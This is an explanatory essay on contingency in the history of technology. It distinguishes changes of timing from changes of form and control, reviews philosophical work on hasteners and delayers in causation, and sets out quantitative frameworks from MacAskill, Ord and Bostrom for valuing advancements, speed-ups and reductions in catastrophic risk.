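# Contingency of timing and contingency of outcome in the history of technology

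## What it means to say a technology could have gone differently

In the history of technology, contingency is the extent to which a development could have gone differently. Historians, economists and philosophers have asked whether the steam engine or the cheap motor car would have come about without the people who made them, and if so when, in what form and under whose control. People now ask the same about artificial intelligence and the companies that build it.

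In everyday talk, people tend to confuse whether a technology could have arrived at a different time with whether it could have turned out differently. Someone who says "without her we would never have had it" may mean that it would have come later, or that something rather different would have come in its place, and those are very different claims about what she did. Some choices change only when a technology arrives, while others permanently change what it is like or who controls it. To distinguish them, we have to compare what happened with what might have happened instead, and that comparison needs its own vocabulary.

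### Counterfactuals and baselines

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some event or choice had been different. Moynihan (2026), in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, gives the everyday example of a man who would have caught his bus if he had not stopped to buy a coffee. Historians cannot avoid counterfactuals either because, as Schatzberg (2014) explains in *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, the claim that one event caused another implies that the second would not have occurred without the first. A historian who writes that a patent dispute held up an invention is therefore also claiming that the invention would have come sooner without the dispute.

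The "if" part of a counterfactual is false, but the whole statement can still be true or false. Schatzberg's example is some historians' claim that slavery in the United States would have disappeared even without the Civil War. In *Time on the Cross*, Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman presented evidence that slavery would have stayed profitable in the South as long as the law allowed it, and Schatzberg takes this to suggest that the claim is false. This inference is not conclusive, since legislatures can abolish profitable institutions. Schatzberg grants that counterfactual judgments are far less certain than judgments about what did happen, and he separates them from "what if" stories, which he regards as historical fiction.

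A counterfactual needs evidence about real alternatives to be more than fiction. Schatzberg studied the change from wood to metal in aircraft. Metal became standard for high-performance military aircraft in the mid-1930s, but a few dissenters kept working with wood and new synthetic resin glues, and by 1937 there were prototypes in moulded plywood. When aluminium ran short at the start of the Second World War, all the major combatants built wooden aeroplanes, including the very successful de Havilland Mosquito. From this Schatzberg argues that wood could have been used on a much larger scale, and that technical requirements alone did not dictate the choice of metal. The evidence that wood could have been used more widely is good, but it is harder to establish whether manufacturers would have stayed with wood had other decisions been made, and doing so requires a baseline.

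A baseline is the course of events to expect without the choice being judged. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, calls this "business as usual" and warns that it "does not mean doing nothing", since people and organisations go on pursuing their aims whether or not the government steps in. The same applies to inventions. Without a particular inventor, there would still be rivals, customers and money, and a fair baseline has to include what people would have done next. If it assumes that nobody else would ever have tried, any inventor will look indispensable.

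It is easy to pick the wrong comparison. When Ralph Nader attacked the American car industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the manufacturers replied, correctly, that deaths per mile had fallen greatly over the previous decades. As Schatzberg tells it, Nader thought they should have compared their cars with the much safer car that the science and technology of the day already made possible, rather than with earlier cars. A baseline in the sense just defined would be the cars that American firms would have built if they had not made the particular decisions Nader objected to, so neither comparison quite uses one. Those cars might have been safer than the real ones but still much less safe than the car Nader had in mind.

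### Timing, form and control

Contingency of timing means that a choice changed when a development happened, but the same form and control would have come about anyway. Contingency of outcome means that a choice changed the development's lasting form or who controlled it. Form is the design, standard or use that a technology settles into. Control covers who owns the technology, who governs it and who can withhold it from others.

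Imagine a household machine that turns seawater into drinking water. In the baseline history, a public water board releases it in 1950. The machine boils the water and collects the steam, and the board lets any manufacturer copy it. If a minister instead pays for extra research in 1940, several things could follow.

| What follows the grant | Date | Form | Control | Kind of contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
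| The board brings out a boiling machine in 1945 | Five years earlier | Same | Same | Timing |
| The board brings out a machine with a filter in 1945 | Five years earlier | Different | Same | Outcome (form) |
| A private firm brings out a boiling machine in 1945 and keeps others from copying it | Five years earlier | Same | Different | Outcome (control) |
| The board brings out a machine with a filter in 1950 | Same | Different | Same | Outcome (form) |

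The same grant can therefore affect one aspect of a technology and not another. If the board ends up with a filter, the design depended on the minister but the ownership did not. If a private firm ends up with the boiling machine, the ownership depended on the minister but the design did not. The grant could also change the design without changing the date. If both the date and the design change, the case counts as contingency of outcome, because contingency of timing requires that the same form and control would have arrived regardless.

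How many years a difference must survive to count as lasting is a judgment, and people who disagree about a case sometimes disagree only about that. Suppose households buy the filter machine in 1945, find it a nuisance, and have all switched to boiling by 1955. The technology has then settled into the form it would have had without the grant. A difference in control can also fade. If the private firm controls the machine through a patent, then once the patent expires the machine may be as free to copy as it would have been under the board. The example also assumes, without argument, that a machine of 1945 and a machine of 1950 are the same invention.

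The distinction matters because credit, blame and public money all depend on what a choice actually changed. The UK government uses "deadweight" for results that would have happened without an intervention and "additionality" for results that the intervention produced. *Understanding additionality and deadweight*, from What Works Growth, lists achieving results earlier as one way a policy can add something, alongside producing more or reaching new groups. A provisional Civil Service *Policy Evaluation Glossary* calls the pure timing case "acceleration". If a government only brings forward a project that was likely to go ahead anyway, its policy gets credit for the value of the change in timing, not for the project's total benefits. In the seawater example, suppose the machine is worth 10 million a year and something better replaces it in 2000 whatever the minister does. Without the grant,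 the machine yields fifty years of benefit, or 500 million. If the grant affects only the date, it adds five years, or 50 million, so a minister who claims the whole 550 million is claiming eleven times what the grant added. But if the grant also fixed a design that works less well than boiling, the minister is responsible for that shortfall in every year until 2000. Blame works similarly, up to a point. Moynihan observes that we hold a culprit responsible because he could have acted otherwise and the harm would then not have occurred, which suggests less blame for someone who merely hastened a harm that was coming. Whether "somebody else would have done it" is ever a good excuse is a further moral question that comparison with a baseline can't settle.

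### Contingency and chance

Many writers use "contingent" as if it meant "accidental". Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, collected eight uses of the word from historians and social scientists. In one it means chance, in another free choice, and in a third that one thing depends on another. Ballinger concludes that the word has too many meanings to be useful, but it still seems useful if one distinguishes whether an event came about by accident from whether what followed depended on it.

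The answers can come in any combination. The minister in the example may have weighed every argument for a year before paying for the research, and the filter design may still be contingent on that decision. Schatzberg treats human agency as a source of contingency alongside chance, and Moynihan writes of events that hinge "on chance or choice". Conversely, suppose a fire destroys the board's laboratory in 1942, and a second laboratory finishes the same machine, on the same terms, in the same year as the first would have. The fire was an accident, but it made no difference to the date or the outcome.

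The philosopher John Beatty illustrates this second case with a marble in a bowl. *Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty 2006) is about biological evolution, and it contrasts the marble with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's claim that a rerun of the history of life would turn out quite differently. The marble rolls to the same spot from anywhere inside the lip, so an accidental knock that shifts its starting point doesn't change where it ends up.

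Ballinger takes an example from the historian J. B. Bury that shows how the chance reading can mislead. Bury imagined Napoleon dying early in his career, either struck by a meteorite or killed by an assassin who hated his policies. He called the meteorite the purest of contingencies and the assassination less pure, since the assassin's motives were connected to what made Napoleon important. That is a sensible ranking of how accidental the two deaths would have been. But either death would have removed Napoleon, so the ranking doesn't show how much of European history depended on his survival.

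Contingency also does not require randomness. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, points out that a person can believe that every event follows strictly from earlier causes and still think that Archduke Franz Ferdinand might have survived the attack in Sarajevo in 1914, and that the First World War might then not have happened. What historians know about that day is consistent with either result. Someone else with the same belief about causes may think the war would have come anyway. The two disagree about whether histories that start out close together drift apart or come back together. Bouterse adds that a contingent result can still be explained. A book by Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer explains how Robert Boyle's experimental science won out in seventeenth-century England, largely through the allies Boyle had, and this explanation is part of their case that his victory was not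 inevitable.

*Historical contingency* (Ben-Menahem, 1997) turned this idea into a definition by which a result is more contingent the more sensitive it is to its initial conditions. The definition makes contingency a matter of degree and does not refer to chance. It also allows human action to make a difference without requiring a solution to the problem of free will.

Wong identifies a gap in this account in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*. A result may be highly sensitive to an earlier step that was almost bound to happen. Suppose that the filter design depended entirely on the grant, and that anyone who could have held the minister's post in 1940 would have paid it. The design would then have depended on a choice and still been close to inevitable. So one has to ask how likely the choice was to go the other way, as well as how much depended on it. In the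 terms used in *Historicity and Explanation* (2019), which discusses Beatty's work, the later event is "contingent upon" the earlier one, and the earlier one is "contingent per se" if it might not have happened or might have happened differently.

Wong proposes stating contingency as the probability that the result would come about within a specified range of circumstances. That probability depends heavily on the range. The seawater machine might be nearly certain in this country, at this level of wealth, under any minister, but very unlikely across all countries and centuries. Two people can both be right when one calls it inevitable and the other calls it a fluke, if they have different ranges in mind.

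### Two intuitions about technology

Most people start with one of two opposed intuitions about this subject. One is that technology follows a more or less fixed course, which individuals affect only at the margins. The economic historian Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, describes this view without fully sharing it. On this view, the history of steam power would have been only slightly different without James Watt, and there would still have been a cheap mass-produced car without Henry Ford and cheap steel without Henry Bessemer. Mokyr notes that the view has supporters on the left, among followers of Marx, and on the right, among economists who think that competitive markets would have found a replacement for any missing person. Its defenders rely above all on cases in which several people independently came up with the same invention. In economists' terms, there is one stable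 path, and the economy returns to it after every accident, like Beatty's marble.

The opposing intuition is that technology depends on choices. Schatzberg holds that technological change is always a choice of one path among several. Historians who share this intuition look for the machines that lost. David Noble argued that makers of automatic machine tools had a workable alternative to the numerically controlled tools that won, pointing to a prototype that General Electric had built after the Second World War. On this view, the winning design comes to look inevitable mainly because the evidence for the others is forgotten.

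Mokyr leans toward choice and accident rather than a fixed course, but he thinks the usual example is badly chosen. People ask whether there would have been a light bulb without Thomas Edison, but Edison's contemporaries would still have known everything they knew. Mokyr would rather ask whether other cultures would eventually have made one if the Western world had never discovered electricity, and his answer is basically no.

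## When a delayed invention counts as the same invention

The seawater example assumes that a boiling machine of 1945 and a boiling machine of 1950 are the same invention. Someone could reject that, since different engineers might have built the later machine out of different parts. If it was a different machine, the grant did more than change the date, because without it the machine of 1945 would never have existed. Anyone who says that a choice "only changed the date" assumes that the later event would have been the same event. Philosophers of causation have argued about when that is so, mostly with examples of forest fires and broken bottles, and much of what they found carries over to inventions.

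### Fragile and robust events

The philosopher David Lewis defended a counterfactual theory of causation. In its simplest form, the theory is that an event's causes are the earlier events without which it would not have occurred (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). To apply it, one has to know what counts as an event not occurring. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) describes moving a seminar talk from October to December. The move probably changed the discussion a good deal, but he postponed the talk instead of cancelling it because he wanted that very event to take place.

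An event is robust if, like the talk as he thought of it, it could have happened at another time or in another manner and still been the same event. Otherwise, it is fragile. The same occurrence can be described either way. If a student had to hear a talk in October to pass a course, the event that mattered to the student was a talk in October, and the postponement prevented that event.

Lewis thinks there is no determinate answer to how long a delay turns an event into a different one, since speakers have never settled the question and may answer it differently on different occasions. Both extremes give absurd results, though. The Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died sooner or later if nobody had hanged him. If his death is an event that could have happened at any time and in any way, then the hanging didn't cause it, and by the same reasoning nothing ever causes anyone's death. If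 instead the slightest difference makes a different event, then when a full stomach slows a poison, the victim's dinner is among the causes of the death. The same goes for inventions. If the event is only that people get cheap steel at some time or other, probably no single steelmaker brought it about. If the event is the pouring of steel from a particular furnace on a particular morning, then a clerk who posted the order for bricks a day late helped to cause it.

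Lewis avoids the problem by no longer asking whether the event would have been the same. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. So the time of the breaking depended on whether Suzy threw, and Lewis takes this to be enough to make her throw a cause. He also counts changes in how the event happens, so an effect can depend on its cause for whether, when or how it occurs. This is close to the distinction between timing, form and control, and like that distinction it lets us say what a person changed about an invention without first deciding whether the result was the same invention.

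It also has the odd consequence that anyone who delays an event is one of its causes, because changing the event's date would be enough to count as causing it.

### Hasteners and delayers

Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, shows how odd this is. Heavy rain falls in April, and thunderstorms follow in May and June. The forest is too wet to burn in May, but lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May, yet hardly anyone would say that the April rain caused the fire. If April had instead been dry and lightning had started the fire in May, nearly everyone would say that the May lightning caused it, even though the June lightning would otherwise have burned the forest. The rain and the May lightning each changed the date of the fire by about a month, and in both cases the forest would have burned anyway.

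Bennett called this difference between hasteners and delayers the "asymmetry fact" and used an example to show that it is real. Suppose you know only that someone's movement changed when a stone fell off a wall, and you have to guess whether well-informed onlookers would say the movement caused the fall. You have no basis for a guess until you learn when the stone would have fallen otherwise. If it would have fallen later, you will guess yes, and if earlier, no.

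The asymmetry is a problem for anyone who wants a single answer to whether an event shifted in time is still the same event. In Bennett's example, a misunderstanding delays a couple's reconciliation from May to June, and we don't say that the misunderstanding caused it. On the simple counterfactual theory, this must be because the same reconciliation would otherwise have happened in May. In another version, a marriage counsellor brings the reconciliation forward from June to May, and we do say that the counsellor's intervention caused it. On the same theory, this must be because a reconciliation in June would have been a different one. So the May and June reconciliations would have to be both the same event and different events, which is a contradiction.

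One could replace identity with a looser likeness that need not hold in both directions. Bennett thought this likeness would have to be implausibly lopsided, and that nobody would propose it except to save the theory. He concluded that the counterfactual theory doesn't fit our ordinary notion of one event causing another. He later rejected the asymmetry itself, according to a note in Lewis's shorter *Causation as Influence* (2000).

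In 1992 the philosopher Penelope Mackie asked why bringing an event forward should count as causing it when delaying it does not. She explains the difference by prevention, since whoever delays a fire from May to June prevents a fire in May. Lewis adds that we then ask whether the delayer prevented the fire or caused it, forget that both may be true, and answer "prevented". Mackie leans towards the view that delayers are causes, even though it sounds unnatural to call them that.

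Jonathan Schaffer suggested another reason why it sounds unnatural. We think of ourselves as agents who can change the course of events. Hastening an event ends our chances to intervene, while delaying it leaves them open, and we care more about losing those chances because the loss is final. On this account, the lightning and the rain are related to the fire in the same way, and only our interest in them differs.

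Bennett had already rejected a simpler explanation of this kind. If a nurse's therapy delays a patient's stroke by a month, the explanation goes, the therapy did cause the stroke, and we avoid saying so only because it sounds like an accusation. Bennett replied that it would not sound like an accusation if "caused the stroke" meant only "made a difference to when the stroke happened". Schaffer's account partly meets this objection because it offers a reason why we hear hastening and delaying differently. But it has trouble with another of Bennett's examples. A patient has only ten minutes to live because of a clot. Someone massages the clot loose, which saves him from it but sets off another process, and he dies of that two hours later. The massage left more time to intervene, and we still say that it caused his death.

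### How easily an event could have failed to happen

Caroline Touborg's answer is meant to cover such exceptions. She suggests that our judgements follow what she calls an event's security, which depends on how easily the event could have failed to happen. Security usually, though not always, goes along with hastening.

Her account starts with a fairly robust event, such as the burning of this forest, whenever and however it burns. The event's security at an earlier time is how different things would have had to be at that time for the event never to happen. A goal from a free kick has low security if the footballer would have missed had she struck the ball slightly differently, while a goal she scores by rolling the ball into an empty net during training has high security.

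We then compare how secure the later event actually was at that moment with how secure it would have been without an earlier event that is a possible cause. If the later event would have been less secure, the earlier one can count as a cause, provided it meets any other conditions for being a cause. If it would have been just as secure, the earlier event is irrelevant to it. If it would have been more secure, we say that the later event happened in spite of the earlier one.

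One can roughly compare how secure the fires were by counting what would have had to go differently to prevent them. With lightning in May and again in June, the dry forest escapes burning only if both strikes fail. Without the May strike, it escapes if the June strike fails. The May lightning made the fire more secure, so it can be a cause. After a wet April, the forest also escapes if the June strike fails. Without the rain, both strikes would have had to fail, so the rain made the fire less secure, and the fire happened in spite of it.

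Touborg tests the account on two cases, adapted from Mackie, in which our usual judgements about hastening and delaying reverse. Suzy plans a holiday in Greece in October, but a change in her teaching schedule makes that impossible, so she goes in September instead. The change hastened the trip, but she went in spite of it. Billy gets an antidote after a snakebite that would have killed him in two hours, and he dies twelve hours later from a reaction to the antidote. The antidote delayed his death but also caused it. In a third case, Suzy pulls a lever that sends a train down the shorter of two similar tracks, so that it arrives at noon instead of five past.

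| Earlier event | Change of date | What would have stopped the later event altogether | The same, without the earlier event | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May lightning | Fire earlier | No strike in May or June | No strike in June | Cause |
| April rain | Fire later | No strike in June | No strike in May or June | In spite of it |
| New teaching schedule | Holiday earlier | September impossible too | September and October both impossible | In spite of it |
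| Antidote | Death later | Neither poison nor antidote | No poison | Cause |
| Lever | Train earlier | A blockage on the short track | A blockage on the long track | Irrelevant |

The counts simplify her definition, which compares whole states of the world and yields only a ranking, with no unit of security.

The antidote is the least convincing case, because the verdict depends on the table's assumption that Billy's reaction to the antidote was as unavoidable as the effect of the poison. Suppose instead that nearly everyone tolerates the antidote and that he was very unlucky. Then he could easily have survived after receiving it, whereas without it he would almost certainly have died. By Touborg's test he died in spite of the antidote, yet it still seems right to say that the antidote killed him. Her account therefore seems better at measuring how an event changed the prospects of a result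 than at capturing every use of "cause". That is no great loss for judging inventions, because there we want to know about the prospects of the result.

Her account also explains why hasteners are usually causes. The obvious way to hasten an event is to add a new cause that acts before a slower one, which remains as a backup. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an assassin shoots a dictator, and a second assassin, who has also taken aim, holds his fire when he sees the first pull the trigger. By contrast, the obvious way to delay an event is to block the faster cause, so that the slower one produces the event and no backup remains.

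### Choosing the description of an invention

Touborg's test distinguishes between hasteners that a comparison of dates would treat alike. Suppose the robust event is that a household seawater machine comes into use, and the minister's money brings it forward from 1950 to 1945. The minister might pay a second laboratory to work alongside the water board. If that laboratory finishes first, the grant is like the May lightning, since the board would still have produced the machine if the laboratory had failed. The minister might instead buy better equipment for the board's existing team. If the equipment doesn't make the team likelier to succeed, this grant changes only the date, like the lever. Or the minister might close a rival laboratory and transfer its engineers to the board. The machine still arrives in 1945, but in spite of the loss of the backup, since everything now depends on a single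 team. The earlier calculation would credit each grant with the same 50 million for saving five years, but only the first made it more certain that people would get the machine at all.

The result also depends on how one describes the event. "A nuclear weapon is built" is a robust event, while "the United States alone has one in 1945" is a fragile one. Any change that prevented nuclear weapons altogether would also have prevented the American monopoly of 1945, but a six-month delay in the American project would have prevented only the monopoly. So the smallest change that would have prevented the monopoly cannot be larger than the smallest change that would have prevented the weapons, and it was surely much smaller. For any invention, adding details to the description can make the event less secure but never more secure.

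The way a person describes an invention can determine whether it looks inevitable before they examine any evidence. Two historians who disagree over whether the atomic bomb was bound to come may have different events in mind, as well as different ranges of circumstances. Anyone who lists independent inventors of "the telephone" has also chosen how to describe the invention.

A sensible rule is to state the feature in question before judging its contingency. Schaffer's account of causation makes this easier. He holds that a causal claim has four places, so that one thing rather than another causes one result rather than another. The April rain, rather than a dry April, caused the forest to burn in June rather than May, but it did not cause the forest to burn rather than survive. Once both alternatives are explicit, much of the puzzle about hasteners and delayers disappears. For the seawater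 machine, we can say that the grant, rather than no grant, caused the machine to arrive in 1945 rather than 1950, and leave open whether it caused households to have a filter rather than a boiler.

The rule also resolves the objection about the two boiling machines. Contingency of timing requires describing an invention by its form and control, without its date. On that description, a machine of 1945 and a machine of 1950 are the same invention if both boil the water and both are free to copy, even if different engineers built them. If the description included the date, any change of date would produce a different invention, and it would be impossible to change only the timing.

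The date belongs in the description when something else depends on it. If the town's wells run dry in 1947, the event that matters to the town is having a machine by then, and a grant that brings the machine forward from 1950 to 1945 decides whether that event happens. Which features matter depends on what the judgement is for. A health official may care only that households have clean water, whereas a manufacturer wants to know who can withhold the design.

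An argument has to use the same description of the invention throughout. Suppose the minister takes credit for the filter machine of 1945, arguing that nobody else would have paid for it. When people complain that the filters clog, the minister replies that households would have had some machine by 1950 anyway. The minister has switched from a particular design and date to any machine at all. If the minister takes credit for that design, the minister also has to accept blame for its clogged filters.

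## How to measure a change of date

Once we have settled on a description of an invention, we can ask how much of it depended on a given choice. The seawater example gives a rough measure, since a minister whose grant changed only the date could claim credit for one-eleventh of the machine's value. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) turn this kind of calculation into a general method in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*.

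### Significance, persistence and contingency

The method applies to a feature of the world, which can be any source of value or disvalue. Their examples include a headache, the future existence of civilisation and the prevalence of QWERTY keyboards. Let *T* be how long the feature lasts if some event happens, and *V* the total value it contributes over that time. Let Δ*T* and Δ*V* be the differences that the event makes to these two amounts, compared with the baseline. The three measures are then:

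- significance = Δ*V* / Δ*T*
- persistence = *T*
- contingency = Δ*T* / *T*

If we multiply the three, *T* and Δ*T* cancel and leave Δ*V*, the value the event added. We don't need this method if we already know Δ*V*, but it helps when we can only guess at each part separately. Even rough guesses can be informative, because events may differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

Significance is the easiest of the three to misread, because it is the average value per unit of time over the *extra* time, not the feature's whole life. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a feature whose value doubles in each period.

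| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the feature is present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Present without the event | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Present with the event | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The event makes the feature last four periods instead of two, so its persistence is 4 and its contingency is ½. The two extra periods have values of 1 and 8, so the significance is their average, 4.5. The product is 4.5 × 4 × ½ = 9, which matches the total value of the two extra periods. Using the average over all four periods, 3.75, would incorrectly give 7.5.

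Suppose an engineer brings out a device that stays in use for 100 years. Without her, a rival would have brought out the same device five years later, and something better would have replaced it on the same date. People have the device for 100 years instead of 95, so its existence is 5 per cent contingent on her. Suppose she also chose the layout of its controls, which every later maker copied, and the rival would have chosen a different layout that would have lasted just as long. Her layout is then in use for 100 years instead of none, so it is 100 per cent contingent on her.

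These two figures describe the same engineer and the same device, and averaging them would make no sense. Suppose the device is worth 10 million a year with the rival's layout and 9 million a year with hers. By bringing the device forward, she added 10 million a year for five years, or 50 million. By locking in a worse layout, she took away 1 million a year for 100 years, or 100 million. People ended up 50 million worse off than if she had left the device to her rival. A layout only 5 per cent worse would have cancelled the whole benefit of having the device sooner.

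So the measure has to be applied to each feature separately and the results added up. MacAskill and colleagues do this in the simplest case, where the value of the world is the sum of the values of its features, but they acknowledge that it may be hard to find a list of features for which this holds. In the example, adding the values works only because the layout's value is defined as a difference from the rival's layout, as a layout has no value without a device to put it on.

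The 5 per cent figure also assumes that the device's replacement arrives on a fixed date. If the replacement builds on the device, it may arrive five years earlier too. The device then lasts 100 years either way, so Δ*T* and the device's contingency are both zero. Calculating significance would now require dividing by zero, so we can't use the method to value the change, although a shift in dates can matter even when duration stays the same. In the table above, moving a two-period feature from periods 2 and 3 to periods 1 and 2 would leave its duration unchanged but cut its value from 6 to 3.

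MacAskill and colleagues sketch an alternative that can handle this case. Significance becomes *V* / *T*, the feature's average value given the event, and contingency becomes Δ*V* / *V*, the change in its value as a share of that value. For the shifted feature, this gives 1.5 × 2 × −1 = −3, which is correct. They acknowledge that this makes contingency harder to estimate. One has to know how the event changed the feature's total value, which is usually what one was trying to find out.

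Usually we don't know what a rival would have done, so we have to work with expected durations. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival would have brought out the device five years later, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody else would have made it before a newer technology replaced it. The expected duration without the engineer is 0.9 × 95, or 85.5 years instead of 100, so the device's existence is 14.5 per cent contingent on her. Ten of those points come from the small chance that nobody else would have made the device, and only 4.5 from the likely delay of five years. If we misjudge the delay by a year, the answer changes by less than one percentage point. For many inventions, it will therefore be more important to find out how likely it was that someone else would have made the device than exactly when they would have done so.

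### Moving the whole future earlier

If an engineer makes a device available earlier, whatever people build on it may also come earlier. In the extreme case, everything that follows could happen earlier by the same amount. Toby Ord calls this an advancement in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* and roughly estimates its value.

Ord, a philosopher, draws a curve of the value humanity achieves at each moment, so that the area under the curve from now until humanity's end is the total value of its future. This requires that we can at least roughly quantify value and add it up across different times. He also gives later value the same weight as earlier value, whereas economists often discount the future.

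An advancement shifts the curve left by a small amount of time, which Ord writes as δ*t*. If the shift is one year, we can divide the future into three pieces: A is the coming year, B runs from the end of that year until humanity's end, and C is the year that would have followed if humanity had not ended. Without the advancement, people get A and B. With it, they skip A, because they start where they would otherwise have been a year from now. They then get B, followed by C if humanity's end stays on the same date, but not if the end also moves a year earlier.

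| | The end stays fixed | The end moves earlier too |
|---|---|---|
| Future without the advancement | A + B | A + B |
| Future with the advancement | B + C | B |
| Difference | C − A | −A |
| Approximate value | (final value − present value) × shift | −(present value) × shift |
| Present value 1, final value 10, shift of one year | +9 | −1 |

The approximations treat A and C as rectangles whose width is the shift and whose height is the value per year, either now or at the end. Ord estimates that they are accurate to within 5 per cent for shifts of up to a year, if that value changes by less than 5 per cent a year. He thinks a shift of a whole year would be very hard to achieve, since it might take something like a year's effort from everyone alive.

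Neither formula includes the length of the future. An advancement lasts as long as humanity does, but it is worth the same whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion, unless a longer future also reaches a higher level of value.

Whether advancing progress is good or bad overall depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* compares the case where it does to skipping a good early track on an album that gets steadily better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song. Ord counts the sun burning out, an asteroid or a supervolcano as ends that progress wouldn't move, and nuclear war, exhausted resources and the slow accumulation of bureaucracy as ends that it might bring forward. Historians can show that progress has improved people's lives, but they can't tell from that evidence which kind of end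 awaits us.

Ord stresses that he is not arguing that progress is bad, and on his own figures advancing it can have positive expected value. Let *p* be the probability that the end is fixed. With the numbers in the table, the expected value of a one-year advancement is 9*p* − (1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 1, which is positive if *p* is more than 10 per cent. He finds this approach promising. The 10 per cent threshold assumes that the final years will be about ten times as good as the present ones. If they will be only twice as good, *p* must exceed one half.

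The effects of most shifts probably fade long before humanity ends. If an advancement stops having any effect before then, one replaces the final value per year in the first formula with the value per year when the effect stops. If that value is 4, a one-year shift is worth about 3. This case is closer to ordinary inventions, whose early arrival may matter for a few decades and then make no difference.

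A delay is an advancement with a negative shift, so the same formulas apply with the signs reversed. For example, if the engineer's rival had brought out the device instead of her, it would have appeared five years later.

### Speed-ups that would have happened anyway

An advancement puts people a fixed number of years ahead. A speed-up, in Ord's terms, makes them progress faster from then on, so that they achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101 and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. Because the lead keeps growing, the value of a speed-up depends on how long the future is.

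Ord approximates the value of a speed-up by a factor *g*, with a fixed end, as (final value − average value) × (1 − 1/*g*) × the length of the future. Suppose the future lasts 1,000 years, with an average value of 6 and a final value of 10. A 1 per cent speed-up is worth about 4 × 0.0099 × 1,000, or nearly 40, against 9 for the one-year advancement. Over a million years, the speed-up would be worth a thousand times more, but the advancement would still be worth 9. If the end moves earlier too, the speed-up reduces total value by about 59 over 1,000 years, because people live through the same history but spend less time on each part.

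Ord points out that if a speed-up is possible at all, it was probably going to happen sooner or later, so someone who causes one has probably only produced an advancement, like someone who brings an invention forward. Suppose that a reformer finds a way of organising research that makes all progress 1 per cent faster, and that others would otherwise have found it 100 years later. During those 100 years, people achieve 101 years' worth of progress. After that, progress would have been equally fast without the reformer, so the lead stays at about one year. The reformer has therefore caused an advancement of about a year, worth 9 rather than 40.

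Ord thinks the agricultural revolution would probably have happened eventually anyway, since farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world. He says scholars disagree more about whether the industrial revolution would ever have happened if it hadn't started as it did. The phonetic alphabet may be a better candidate for a contingent speed-up, because it appeared only once.

An ordinary increase in effort can produce a mixture of the two, acting like a speed-up at first and an advancement later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper on pacing AI, contains a formula for the date at which an AI system reaches a given level of capability when a constant share of growing resources goes into research. Suppose that those resources grow at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year and that, at any given level, progress is proportional to research spending. If a developer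 doubles the share, a milestone due in one year arrives about five months early, and one due in ten years arrives about 1.4 years early. No milestone arrives more than about 1.4 years early, because the resources would have doubled in that time anyway.

Ord applies the same test to changes that would raise the level of value rather than shift it in time. He calls a permanent improvement of a fixed size a gain and a permanent proportional improvement an enhancement. A scientific discovery has lasting benefits, but if somebody else would eventually have made it, the discoverer's contribution is only temporary. Ord thinks a change best avoids this problem if it saves something irreplaceable or comes before a lock-in, after which people can no longer make the improvement. These are cases of contingency of outcome, and like the engineer's layout, their effects accumulate for as long as the difference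 lasts. With the figures above, a 1 per cent enhancement of the 1,000-year future would be worth 60.

### Delay and the risk of catastrophe

In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the loss from delaying a much larger civilisation with the loss from never building it. Stars are burning up energy that such a civilisation could use to support people, so on a view that adds up the value of everyone's life, each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a person who holds this view should care much more about safety than about the speed of technological development.

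Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas we could plausibly change the date of space settlement by years or decades. If the good period would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, roughly the expected loss from one extra percentage point of risk that it never happens. Bostrom therefore judged that reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

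Ord reaches a similar result with his curve. Raising humanity's chance of surviving its near-term dangers from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies the expected value of the whole future by 81/80, so the benefit grows with the length of the future, while the benefit of an advancement does not. If humanity lasts a million years, most of them on a high plateau, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

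Someone who doesn't count merely possible people, or who discounts the distant future, need not accept these exchange rates. For people alive now, a fifty-year delay in a medical technology may well determine whether they ever have it. The comparison has a further difficulty even for someone who accepts Bostrom's way of counting, because it treats speed and safety as separate things to spend effort on, and a change in speed may itself change the risk.

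A change of date affects state risks and transition risks differently, a distinction Ord credits to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates while people remain in a dangerous situation. If two hostile powers have a 0.1 per cent chance of going to war in any year, ten years of hostility carry about ten times the risk of one year. A transition risk belongs to a particular step, such as trying out a dangerous new technology for the first time, and does not simply grow with the time the step takes, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

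The distinction changes the value of an advancement. With a pure transition risk, bringing everything forward by a year also brings the dangerous step forward by a year, with the same chance of disaster. This is the case in which the end moves, and if the present year is worth 1, the advancement loses 1. With a state risk, people who jump forward a year also skip that year's danger. Suppose the expected value of the future is 6,000 and the risk this year is 0.1 per cent. Skipping the year loses 1 and saves 0.1 per cent of 6,000, or 6, so the advancement is worth about 5. Ord mentions this possibility but does not think we can assume it holds.

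### Faster growth and total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents an economic model in which it often does hold. The model's hazard rate is the probability per year of a catastrophe that destroys humanity or does equally complete and permanent damage. The area under a graph of the hazard rate over time is the cumulative risk *X*, and the probability that the catastrophe never happens is *e* to the power −*X*.

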